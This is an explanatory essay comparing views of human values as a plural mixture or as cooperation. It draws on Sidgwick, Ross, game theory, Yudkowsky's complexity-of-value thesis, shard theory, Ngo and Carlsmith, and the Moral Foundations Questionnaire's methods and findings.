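# Human Values: A Mixture of Moral Foundations or a Simpler Ethic of Cooperation

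## What it means for values to be a mixture, and what it means for them to be cooperative

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake and the standards by which they judge themselves and one another. Philosophers have long disagreed about how many basic values there are, and in recent decades psychologists, anthropologists and biologists have joined the argument with surveys, experiments and mathematical models. One camp describes human values as a mixture of evolved intuitions and local rules of thumb that nobody designed and that are only partly consistent. Another holds that moral values can be reduced to cooperation. Others claim only that effective altruists have simplified their values into something closer to what a game theorist would recommend.

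Two people argued for the first two positions in a short exchange on an online forum, under a post about how to reform academic philosophy. The post's author urged ethicists to accept that human values are an evolved mixture that no short set of rules can capture. A commenter objected that morality, at least, is all about "game theory masquerading as values". The author answered that this might be true of some conceptions of morality, but that people also use the word for purity, sanctity, the dignity of the living and the dead, and the refusal even to think about certain trade-offs. Someone who would not sell a grandparent's body at any price, for example, does not seem to be acting as a player in a game. The author granted that centuries of reflection might leave people with simpler values, since people like simplicity and symmetry, but said they might just as well end up with more complicated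 ones.

The author and the commenter were partly talking about different things, because the commenter saw a real division between moral values and other values and the author thought it unimportant. The word "good" is used for both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes "pleasure is good" from "it is good that you came", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "that is a good knife", and a person can say any of these without making a moral judgement. People also value music, jokes and a view of the sea. So one can consistently hold that morality reduces to cooperation and that human values in general do not reduce to any one thing. Evidence about moral judgement bears only indirectly on the question of human values as a whole.

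Counting values also requires excluding whatever people want only as a means, such as money. Knowledge is harder to classify. John Stuart Mill was committed to treating it as valuable for what it leads to, while G. E. Moore listed it among things good in themselves.

### Origin, length and consistency

People who call values simple may mean that all values came from one source or serve one function. They may instead mean that someone could write down what people care about in a few lines and leave out nothing important. The denial of this second claim is called the complexity of value. Or they may mean that values are consistent, so that they never conflict or people have a settled rule for ranking them when they do. Writers often slide from one of these claims to another, but none of them follows from the others.

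Suppose several villages in hilly country each have a one-lane bridge with no traffic lights. Drivers need some way to settle who crosses first, and every rule they come up with serves that single function. In one village, whoever arrives first goes first. In another, drivers give way to the vehicle coming uphill, because it is hard to restart on a slope. In a third, they give way to the heavier load. Any of these rules works as long as everybody nearby follows it. Then the villages grow into one town, all the rules survive, and an empty car reaches a bridge just before a loaded lorry. The car should cross first under the arrival rule, but the lorry should under the weight rule. Each driver may feel that the other is behaving disgracefully, and neither is thinking about traffic flow. The rules conflict even though they all serve the same function, so a visitor who knew the function would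 still have to ask which rules the locals follow.

A moral code's consistency is also independent of its length. "Do what your mother tells you and do what your father tells you" is short, but it gives contradictory instructions when the parents disagree. A statute book with ten thousand clauses ranked in strict order of priority is consistent.

The number of basic values does not determine whether they give clear verdicts, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. On one reading of Mill, happiness is the only basic value, but it comes through higher and lower pleasures, and there may be no fact about whether someone with slightly more of the higher is happier than someone with much more of the lower. The second example shows that a difference in kind does not by itself prevent comparison. Suppose nobody can rank the sculptor Rodin against the composer Mozart as artists.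 Rodin is still plainly a better artist than Salieri, even though Salieri, like Mozart, was a better composer than Rodin.

Monists, who believe in one basic value, also argue that if pleasure and knowledge are both valuable, something must explain why, and that the explanation must be a deeper value that includes both. The second claim is doubtful, because the explanation need not be another value. Similarly, a biologist might show that loyalty and fairness both spread because they helped people work together, but people would still hold them as two separate values.

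### Sidgwick, Ross and the heap of duties

Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907) is the classic attempt to find out whether ordinary morality can be stated precisely and consistently. Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, granted that ordinary moral opinions are in many points "loose, shifting, and mutually contradictory", but he thought it unfair to stop there, since clear principles might still be found among them. He spent eight chapters stating the common rules as exactly as he could, then put them to four tests. To pass, a principle had to have clear and precise terms, still seem self-evident after careful reflection, not conflict with other principles of the same standing, and not be denied by people no more likely to be wrong than oneself.

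The duty to keep promises looked like the best candidate. Nearly everyone accepts it, but conscientious people disagree about whether to keep a promise that was extracted by force, that rested on a false statement, or that would now injure the person it was made to. Sidgwick concluded that people had been confident in the duty because they hadn't considered such cases, and he noticed that some of the exceptions they propose already depend on how much harm or benefit will follow. He also found no clear independent principle when he pressed for a definition of purity, the forum author's leading example, which people seem reluctant to define at all. He still thought common morality might be perfectly adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, and that its defects become serious only when somebody tries to turn it into a system.

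The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought it was a mistake to demand a single moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he complained that his rivals over-simplified moral life, since people deciding whether to keep a promise think mostly about having made it and much less about the consequences. Ross settled on five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to do as much good as possible, and not to injure others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that they count for or against an act but do not settle the matter alone. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes upon a road accident has a reason to keep the appointment and a stronger reason to stop. They should stop, but they still owe the friend an apology for being late.

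This bears on Sidgwick's consistency test. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick's case against such duties fails largely because he never clearly grasped the idea that Ross later introduced. Conflicting duties contradict each other if they are exceptionless rules, but not if each is only a reason to act. Hurka is right that the contradiction disappears, but a practical difficulty remains. Sidgwick also wanted to know which duty should take priority, and people who disagree about the weights have no further principle to consult.

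Critics complained that Ross's list of duties was an unconnected heap, with no reason for including some duties and not others, and that without a ranking it gives no guidance when duties conflict. David McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) defends Ross against both complaints. Ross tried to derive most of the moral rules people recite from a few basic duties. Lying, for instance, is wrong because it usually injures someone and because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think. Where neither ground applies, as in the card game Cheat, in which players have to lie, lying is not wrong. Ross also shortened his own list by treating justice and self-improvement as part of the duty to do good. McNaughton answers the complaint that the remaining duties are unconnected by pointing out that Euclid's geometry is a system even though it has five axioms.

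The comparison is a little generous to Ross, since nobody has to weigh one of Euclid's axioms against another. Ross did hold that the duty not to harm is generally heavier than the duty to do good, though enough good can outweigh it. McNaughton shows that some familiar verdicts do not need this ranking. If a person could save one life by killing someone else, the gain and the loss roughly cancel, so the duty to do good favours neither course, and the duty not to injure is enough to rule out the killing. If the killing would save five lives, or five hundred, the two duties have to be weighed against each other, and Ross left that to judgement.

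Ross's morality has a fairly short description, contains no outright contradiction and has only a rough order of priority. He was open-minded about its origins. He even suggested that some of the most strongly felt repulsions might be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes, and so might deserve less respect than they get. McNaughton mentions a possibility that Ross did not explore, which is that a single theory might justify all the basic duties without merging them, although it is unclear how distinct they would then remain. Oliver Scott Curry's morality-as-cooperation offers an explanation with roughly that structure, in which morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, with its handful of innate sensitivities that cultures develop differently, is more like Ross's list.

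Utilitarianism is the most familiar short description of morality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) defines it as the view that right actions are those that maximise aggregate happiness. For a utilitarian, promises and gratitude matter only through their effects on how well lives go. Sidgwick based the view on the idea that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's. Yet he also found it hard to deny that sacrificing one's own happiness is irrational, and he never reconciled the two principles.

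Effective altruism is a much younger movement that resembles utilitarianism in some ways. Effective altruists are committed to helping others impartially and as much as possible for the resources spent. In practice, they compare charities, careers or research projects by how much good each pound or hour achieves. This commitment is narrower than utilitarianism because it need not be the whole of a person's morality. Someone can hold it alongside ordinary loyalties and a firm refusal to harm some people to benefit others.

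### Cooperation in game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and a stranger agree to swap closed bags of goods and then part. Each can cooperate by filling the bag as promised or defect by handing over an empty one. The numbers below are what each gets from the swap, with Ann's payoff first.

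| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ann does better by defecting whatever Bob does, and Bob is in the same position. If each does what is best for themselves, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, but mutual cooperation is not, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

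A game theorist would therefore advise a selfish player to cheat in a single anonymous swap, but repetition can change that advice. Suppose each swap is followed by another with probability *p*, and both players follow the strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". A player who sticks to it gets 3 per round for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) rounds, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who cheats at once gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Sticking to the strategy does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. At *p* = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for sticking to it and 14 for cheating.

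Biologists use the same arithmetic without assuming that anyone calculates. Traits whose bearers earn more spread through inheritance or imitation, and a trait is evolutionarily stable if a few mutants with a different trait cannot outcompete it. At *p* = 0.9, conditional cooperation and habitual cheating are both stable, because a rare cheat among these conditional cooperators earns 14 against their 30, and a rare conditional cooperator among habitual cheats earns 9 against their 10. Which trait a society ends up with therefore depends on where it started.

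In a coordination game, no player gains by cheating. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the only reason to prefer one is that everyone else already follows it. British and French drivers follow opposite rules but have solved the same problem, so cultural variation alone is not evidence that a set of rules has nothing to do with cooperation. However, this flexibility also allows an ingenious theorist to find a cooperation problem behind almost any custom after the fact. To be useful, a cooperative theory has to predict which customs people will not have.

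The payoffs need not measure self-interest, either. If Ann and Bob each care only about the total the two of them receive, the outcomes are worth 6, 5 and 2 to both, so cooperating is better whatever the other does and the dilemma disappears. But if Ann wants to help farm animals, Bob wants to restore cathedrals, and the numbers in the table measure progress towards each one's cause, the dilemma returns even though neither has a selfish motive. Altruists who would cooperate easily if they shared an aim can cheat each other as thoroughly as selfish people when their aims differ.

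### Three senses of "cooperation-centred"

Calling morality cooperation-centred can be a historical claim that moral feelings evolved because they helped the people who had them to cooperate. That claim doesn't settle what those feelings are about now. A tourist who is angry at a queue-jumper in a city she will never visit again gains nothing from her anger, and she isn't trying to sustain the practice of queueing.

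In another sense, the phrase means that rules now help a group work together. A company's code of conduct can do this even if a committee wrote it last year and it has no evolutionary history. The group's purposes may be terrible. Raiders with strict norms about loyalty, courage and the fair division of plunder cooperate well with one another while harming the villagers they rob.

The phrase can also refer to a principle of accommodating other agents' aims, including aims one does not share. The raiders do not apply this principle to the villagers. An altruist may also lack it. A fundraiser whose concern for others is wide and sincere still defects if she is so sure of her cause's importance that she misleads donors who would rather support another. Two merchants who care nothing for each other can accommodate each other for decades by contract.

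Evidence that morality is cooperative in one of these senses may not be evidence that it is cooperative in another. If people everywhere admire loyalty, that is evidence about the rules that hold groups together, but loyalty may also make groups less cooperative with each other. Whether effective altruists are unusually cooperative depends largely on how they treat people with other aims, which can't be determined from their generosity alone. The commenter's phrase about game theory in disguise fits the evolutionary sense best, since feelings can lead people to do what a strategic calculation would favour without anyone making the calculation. The refusal to sell a grandparent's body might have evolved this way, perhaps as a sign of steadfastness that allies could rely on, but the person refusing would still be thinking about the grandparent.

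## The thesis that human values have no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, is the best-known defender of the complexity of value thesis. According to the Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value*, the thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because one line of code can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

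Yudkowsky approached the question as an engineering problem. In GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, a reference article he last edited in 2016, he considers someone who has to write out an AI's goals in full, with no chance for the AI to study people afterwards. He thinks those goals would have to contain a great deal of information. If the AI could study people, the instruction could be as short as "do what people would want", and the AI would have to learn all the detail from them. He also rules out a short program that finds human values by re-running evolution until some species resembles humanity. If such a program exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values is strictly speaking low, but the program would take too much computation to run, and the thesis only covers descriptions that someone could use.

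### Many drives from one process

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) starts from the fact that natural selection favours only what leaves more copies of an organism's genes, including the copies in its relatives. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of this quantity before the twentieth century, and people who understand it still use contraception. An animal could in principle want only descendants and work out everything else from that goal. It would eat because starving animals have no young, and give up sweets on learning that they were bad for it.

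He attributes the absence of such animals to the order in which reward learning and planning evolved. Brains that learned from rewards existed for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. An animal without foresight can't reason that sugar in autumn becomes fat that lasts the winter and lets it mate in spring, but it can find apples delicious and learn how to get more. Evolution produced separate rewards for eating, mating, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances, so its single goal, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and natural selection works by small changes.

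This is a plausible account of how one process could leave people with many separate wants, but it doesn't establish how many. The essay lists perhaps a dozen drives, and a description of them might fit on a page. The evolutionary story is also less certain than the essay suggests. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, originally treated the story as fact, but an editor later reworded it as "one hypothesis".

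To show the variety of human values, Yudkowsky uses a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list begins with life, consciousness and health, includes pleasure, truth, beauty, love, justice, power, freedom and adventure, and ends with a good reputation and "etc." Cooperation appears once, next to friendship, and some items, such as beauty and adventure, have little to do with morality.

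People might want some of these things only as means to others. People with a little more freedom are often a little happier, so perhaps they want freedom for the sake of happiness. Yudkowsky tests this by considering other ways to get the happiness. An agent that cared only about happiness, and could maximize it, would skip freedom and produce a large number of brains permanently set to maximum pleasure. Anyone horrified by that outcome wants something besides happiness. This is a good test, but it relies on people's reactions to situations very unlike any they have met, and Sidgwick found that confident reactions to ordinary cases often fail in strange ones.

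Even a single value may take a long time to specify, because each answer can leave another question open. Suppose someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When told that the person's friends should be real, the AI asks what makes a friendship good.

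Yudkowsky also argues that attempts to compress all this into one principle will probably fail, because most long strings of data can't be compressed. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256<sup>10</sup> times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990 bytes. Only about one 1,000-byte string in 10<sup>24</sup> could therefore have a 990-byte description of its own. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not. Records of the planets' positions also look long and irregular, yet astronomers compressed them into a few laws. Yudkowsky accepts that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is how a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity, but he denies that values have one. The counting argument gives little support to that denial, which depends mostly on Frankena's list and the failure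 of past simplifications.

### Leaving one value out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that losing a single value could ruin the future. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the wish for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might settle for the feeling. The Alignment Forum compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's telephone number correctly, which does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to the friend. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities it would be worst to lose.

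One objection is that any capable agent would develop something like boredom, since agents that keep doing the same thing rarely learn anything useful. Yudkowsky replies that exploring for gain differs from wanting novelty for its own sake. A diner who only wants the best meal would try several restaurants, pick the best one and go there every night. Most people would eventually want a change, even if they knew the other restaurants were worse.

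The claims about evolution and about the independence of people's wants are psychological, so evidence about people can support or undermine them. The claim that human values are fragile is mainly about powerful AI. A man who plays the same record every evening for forty years does no great harm, because he controls only his own living room and his neighbours have other tastes. A missing value becomes catastrophic only if something pursues the incomplete set to the limit and nobody can stop it. Human values could therefore be a complicated mixture without being fragile in ordinary life.

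### Learned values and inherited ones

Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, explains the mixture differently. It describes values as influences on decisions, shaped by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a lasting tendency, or shard, that favours friendship when friends are around. Other rewards produce other shards, which can conflict with this one.

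Yudkowsky and the shard theorists agree that people don't pursue reproduction itself, but they disagree about where the complexity of human values comes from. Pope and Turner think that people inherit only crude rewards and learn the rest. They argue, for instance, that genes could not directly make people fear death, because the idea of death forms in different neurons in different brains and genes cannot specify which ones. The length of a description of human values therefore depends on whether it covers the inherited rewards or everything a person comes to want. A commenter in the debate that followed guessed that the inherited reward system might take thousands of lines of code to describe, and everything one adult wants might take millions or billions.

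The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this leaves too little to inheritance. He argued that genes can shape values without a way to locate finished ideas in the brain, just as they shape the spine without a way to check the finished spine. Genetic variants produce slightly different brains, and the variants that work better spread. Miller's main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious, moral and food preferences are also heritable to some degree. Several traits become more heritable as children grow up, and Miller thought a theory of early rewards followed by learning could not easily explain this.

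The figures rule out the idea that upbringing alone determines people's values, but Pope and Turner did not hold that view. Their defenders replied that genes could influence values through the reward system. A child who finds order unusually satisfying may have no political opinions until she grows up and encounters a party that promises order. Heritability would then rise with age even though she learned all her opinions. Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability*, accepts that studies linking genes to traits don't lead directly to clear explanations of how the traits arise. Miller's evidence is stronger against a blank slate than against the view that people acquire their values by learning.

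Shard theory has other gaps. *Shard Theory*, an essay comparing the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that it rightly stresses context but neglects deliberate thought and culture. People acquire many of their aims by imitating others or being told things, without having been rewarded themselves. Somebody on a diet can also notice a craving for a sweet drink and resist it, though not reliably. Experience can't fully explain values either, since a dog that grew up with the same rewards as a child would still have a dog's values.

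Miller also distinguished between kinds of value. In the standard theory of rational choice, a liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's refusal to eat pork are both preferences that differ only in weight. But people readily trade the first for other things and may regard any trade of the second as forbidden. The two also spread differently between people and change at different ages. This fits the case of the grandparent's body, since the grandchild does not simply put a very high price on it. A full description of someone's values would have to include which trades they would consider, as well as how much they care about each thing.

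### Did the variety come from abundance?

David Manheim has argued that human values were once simple. Early humans wanted food, sex and victory over their rivals, and scarcity kept them busy with these. People with plenty to eat still care about food, but they become particular about flavours, and one person's tastes have little to do with another's. Concern for relatives and allies similarly grew into compassion for all humans and animals, along with arguments about how much each should count. On this account, much of the complexity is noise that appears once a simple drive is satisfied.

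A critic replied that once people have met their basic needs, most of what they still want is status, a desire as simple and universal as hunger. In this view, tennis players and computer-game champions both want status but pursue it through different activities. Manheim answered that status doesn't explain varied tastes in food or sex, and that which activities bring prestige depends largely on chance.

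Both views can be right because they describe different things. The short description "People want status" may well explain why somebody spends ten years practising a serve, but not why she chose tennis or what she would lose if the sport disappeared. Another reader pointed out that hunter-gatherers also want happiness and meaning, which suggests that abundance increased the variety of human values but did not create it.

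### Making values simpler on purpose

People can also reduce the number of values they have by reinterpreting existing values as examples of a simpler and broader one. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, calls this *value systematization*. He compares it to the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Just as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data, a person revising their values balances simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism.

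Suppose a woman cares about feeding hungry neighbours, treating dogs gently, keeping promises and burying the dead properly. She notices that the first two, and most of her promises, concern how well others fare. She adopts "make lives go better" as a value in its own right and begins to treat her old concerns as instances of it. She can also apply it to cases she had never considered, such as whether to send money to strangers abroad. Burial doesn't fit the new value, so she could keep it as a second value for the sake of conservatism. For the sake of simplicity, she could instead treat it as a custom that comforts the living, and drop it where it comforts nobody. In discussing AI systems, Ngo notes that a value in this position is vulnerable, because once all the others have merged, discarding the last one simplifies a great deal.

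Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare. They get clear answers where other moralities are vague, but they must accept many conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks the theory appeals mainly to those who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing intuitions. He considers it a milder example when people extend their concern from themselves and their friends to many more people. He also thinks the urge to systematize is unusually strong in morality, since people rarely try to unify their tastes in food.

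Ngo says that many Westerners have systematized the five moral foundations in Haidt's theory by giving priority to care and treating the other four as means to it. As evidence, he says that they are much less likely than others to condemn harmless acts that violate the other foundations, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it. But people who never felt much disgust or deference would give the same answers without having systematized anything. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher would need to know whether people once had the other intuitions and whether they now justify those intuitions by the harm they prevent. Low survey scores for loyalty or purity aren't enough to tell.

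Simpler values don't have to be more cooperative, either. Ngo describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. For example, someone may start out wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause. Two altruists who have simplified their values around different causes are in the same position as Ann and Bob when one wants to help farm animals and the other wants to restore cathedrals.

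### Why fit a simple curve?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anybody should systematize their ethics at all. He compares doing so to drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, which stand for judgements about particular cases. Scientists prefer simple curves because they expect them to be closer to the truth. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral truths independent of what anyone decides, can give the same reason. But an anti-realist, who denies this, seems free to do whatever feels right in each case without systematizing.

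A case from population ethics shows why the thesis matters. Each number stands for how well a person's life goes, and a life above zero is worth living.

| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 101, and 10,000 others at 1 |
| Z | 10,010 people at 2 |

A+ seems better than A because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+ because it has the same number of people, higher total wellbeing and far more equality. Yet many people are sure that A is better than Z, where life is barely worth living, so their preferences are circular.

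A common reply to the anti-realist is that circular preferences cost money. Someone who starts with A might pay a pound to move to A+, another to move to Z and a third to get back to A. Carlsmith finds this argument less persuasive than he once did. People seldom meet such a sequence of offers, and someone who sees it coming can pick one world and stay there. Becoming consistent also means giving up one of three judgements that the person holds, which for some people is a greater loss than a few pounds.

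Carlsmith is also dissatisfied with the answer that some people just like their values to be coherent. That preference would be one more consideration to weigh, and it seems weak next to suffering or joy. He does accept that nobody can live by an outright contradiction, such as both buying a suit and not buying it. Circular preferences can lead to such contradictions. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first seems better because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes, but the second also seems better because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears.

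This is a reason to avoid circular preferences, at least for anyone who accepts that way of comparing lotteries, but it is no reason to prefer a short list of values, since a long list can be just as consistent. Carlsmith himself raises a more serious objection to going by intuition, which is that a slaveholder could have defended his habits in the same way. General principles can expose bad intuitions, although a simple principle can also lead people to discard good ones. Ngo describes a trade-off that people make, but he doesn't show that they would be mistaken to leave their values as they are.

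### Intuitions that rank only some outcomes

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on how to define human values for AI systems, proposes keeping the mixture largely intact. It defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include likings for flowers, truth and mild weather. They also include what each person wants for themselves, such as all the money in the bank, and the compromises that let people live in cooperative groups. Moral intuitions belong mainly to the compromises, so on this view cooperation explains much of morality but only part of what people value.

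According to the essay, evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, meaning that they rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked. Suppose a town could become close-knit with strict customs, or free with looser ties, or everyone in it could die. Nearly everyone ranks the first two outcomes above the third, but shared intuitions don't rank the first two against each other. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so it must rank one of the first two above the other or score them as equal.

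| | Everyone dies | Close-knit town | Free town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Function 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Function 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

All three functions are consistent with the shared intuitions. Functions 1 and 3 rank the two towns differently. Functions 1 and 2 rank them the same way but differ on risk. Under both, a gamble with equal chances of the free town and of everyone dying is worth 1.5 on average. Function 1 favors this gamble over a guaranteed close-knit town, which is worth only 1. Function 2 favors the guaranteed town, which it values at more than 1.5. With ten kinds of living town and no shared ranking among them, more than three and a half million strict orders would be possible. The essay treats this as room for societies to suit their own circumstances.

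A critic replied that human values conflict every day and include a taste for dominance, so nobody should equate them with what is good or safe. The critic added that concern for all humanity is a late development, and that evolved values would favour one's own tribe. The essay's author answered that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share, but conceded that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible but untested stories.

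Restricting the definition to shared intuitions removes many disagreements between people, but it doesn't help when one person's intuitions form a circle. If most people judge A+ better than A, Z better than A+ and A better than Z, their intuitions are not even a partial ordering. No utility function fits them, because it would have to give A a lower number than A+, A+ a lower number than Z, and Z a lower number than A. Anyone using such intuitions to define human values would first have to decide which of the three judgements to give up.

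## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Frankena and Ross drew up their lists of values by reflection. Psychologists have tried to count moral values by surveying large numbers of people, most often with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and Haidt later developed with Jesse Graham and others.

### An innate first draft

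Haidt and his colleagues claim that people are born with a small number of moral sensitivities, which culture then revises. They also claim that people make most moral judgements by quick intuition and reason about them afterwards, and that morality has several foundations, none of which underlies the rest.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, explain "innate" with a metaphor from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which genes write the first draft of the brain and experience revises it, sometimes heavily. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so broke rules about pollution from death. Most Western families would see nothing wrong with a haircut before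 the funeral. If Haidt is right, children in both places begin with the same readiness to find some things polluting, but only some learn to see a haircut that way. A foundation makes certain lessons easy to learn but is not itself a value, and a society could build dozens of virtues on five foundations.

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) sets five criteria for adding a foundation to its list. People must commonly judge others by it, even when they are not involved themselves, and must react to violations with immediate feeling. It must appear in many cultures, though not necessarily all. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it, and biologists must already have a good evolutionary explanation for it. This last criterion stops theorists from inventing an explanation to suit a virtue they favour, although a published explanation can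 also be wrong.

Haidt and Joseph chose the five foundations by comparing lists of virtues from many cultures with existing theories about the evolution of social behaviour and keeping the matches. They did not derive the number from measurement, and they have always treated the list as open to revision.

| Foundation | Proposed evolutionary origin | Example from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
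| Care | Looking after the young and vulnerable | Whether someone was cruel |
| Fairness | Exchanging favours with those who return them | Whether some people got different treatment from others |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions and watching for traitors | Pride in one's country's history |
| Authority | Living in hierarchies, where leaders also have duties | Obeying an officer one disagrees with |
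| Purity | Avoiding disease and contamination | The importance of chastity |

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, and the other three are the binding ones. Most of the origins in the table are solutions to problems of living together. Graham and colleagues define a moral system by its function, which is to restrain selfishness and make social life possible. Haidt's pluralism is therefore compatible with the view that morality evolved for cooperation, and researchers have since used a game-theoretic model to try to derive all five foundations from strategic problems. Purity fits this view least easily, since avoiding rotten meat also benefits a person who lives alone. Graham and colleagues add that purity rules mark a group's boundaries and curb greed and lust, but other psychologists dispute whether purity is a separate foundation.

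### From thirty answers to five scores

The standard questionnaire has thirty scored items. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Each foundation has six items, each scored from 0 to 5, so foundation scores run from 0 to 30. Two extra items, such as one on whether it matters morally that someone was good at maths, catch careless respondents. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

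Researchers use factor analysis to test whether the items belong in those five groups, because six answers can be added into a single score whether or not they belong together. Suppose people who say that cruelty matters a great deal also tend to say the same about protecting the weak, while neither answer helps to predict their views on chastity. A statistician can explain this pattern by assuming that an unseen quantity, or factor, varies from person to person and influences both answers about suffering in the same direction. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If the two items about suffering each have a loading of 0.7 on the same factor, their correlation should be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the chastity item has a loading of 0.7 on a second factor, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.3, its correlation with each of the other items should be only 0.7 × 0.3 ×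 0.7, or about 0.15.

With thirty items there are 435 such pairs, and a good model comes close to the real correlation for nearly all of them. Researchers usually report two measures of fit. The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the model's errors with those of a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. A CFI of 0.80 means that the model removes 80 per cent of the baseline error, and the usual standard is 0.95. The other measure, RMSEA, is the typical size of the remaining error, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be no higher than about 0.06. A model can meet the RMSEA standard but not the CFI standard if the items correlate weakly, because the baseline model then has few large errors, and even small remaining errors are a big share of the total.

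The main validation study, which Graham, Haidt and others published in 2011, compared models with one to six factors using answers from 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that the best model had five correlated factors. Its RMSEA was just under 0.05, but its CFI was only about 0.82. The five-factor model therefore fit the answers better than the alternatives did, but it still did not fit them well.

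### Liberals and conservatives

The theory became famous for a finding about American politics, which Graham and colleagues reported in their 2009 paper. They first asked 1,613 adults, of whom 902 called themselves liberal and 264 conservative, to rate the relevance of fifteen considerations. Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity as less relevant. These differences persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income, and the pattern was similar among Americans, Britons and people from elsewhere. The differences were a matter of degree, since people of every political leaning rated care and fairness as highly relevant and liberals did not dismiss loyalty, authority or purity.

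In a second study, 2,212 Americans also judged moral statements. Their political identity was more closely connected to the binding foundations (standardized coefficients of 0.57 to 0.67, where 0 means no connection) than to care (−0.32) or fairness (−0.43).

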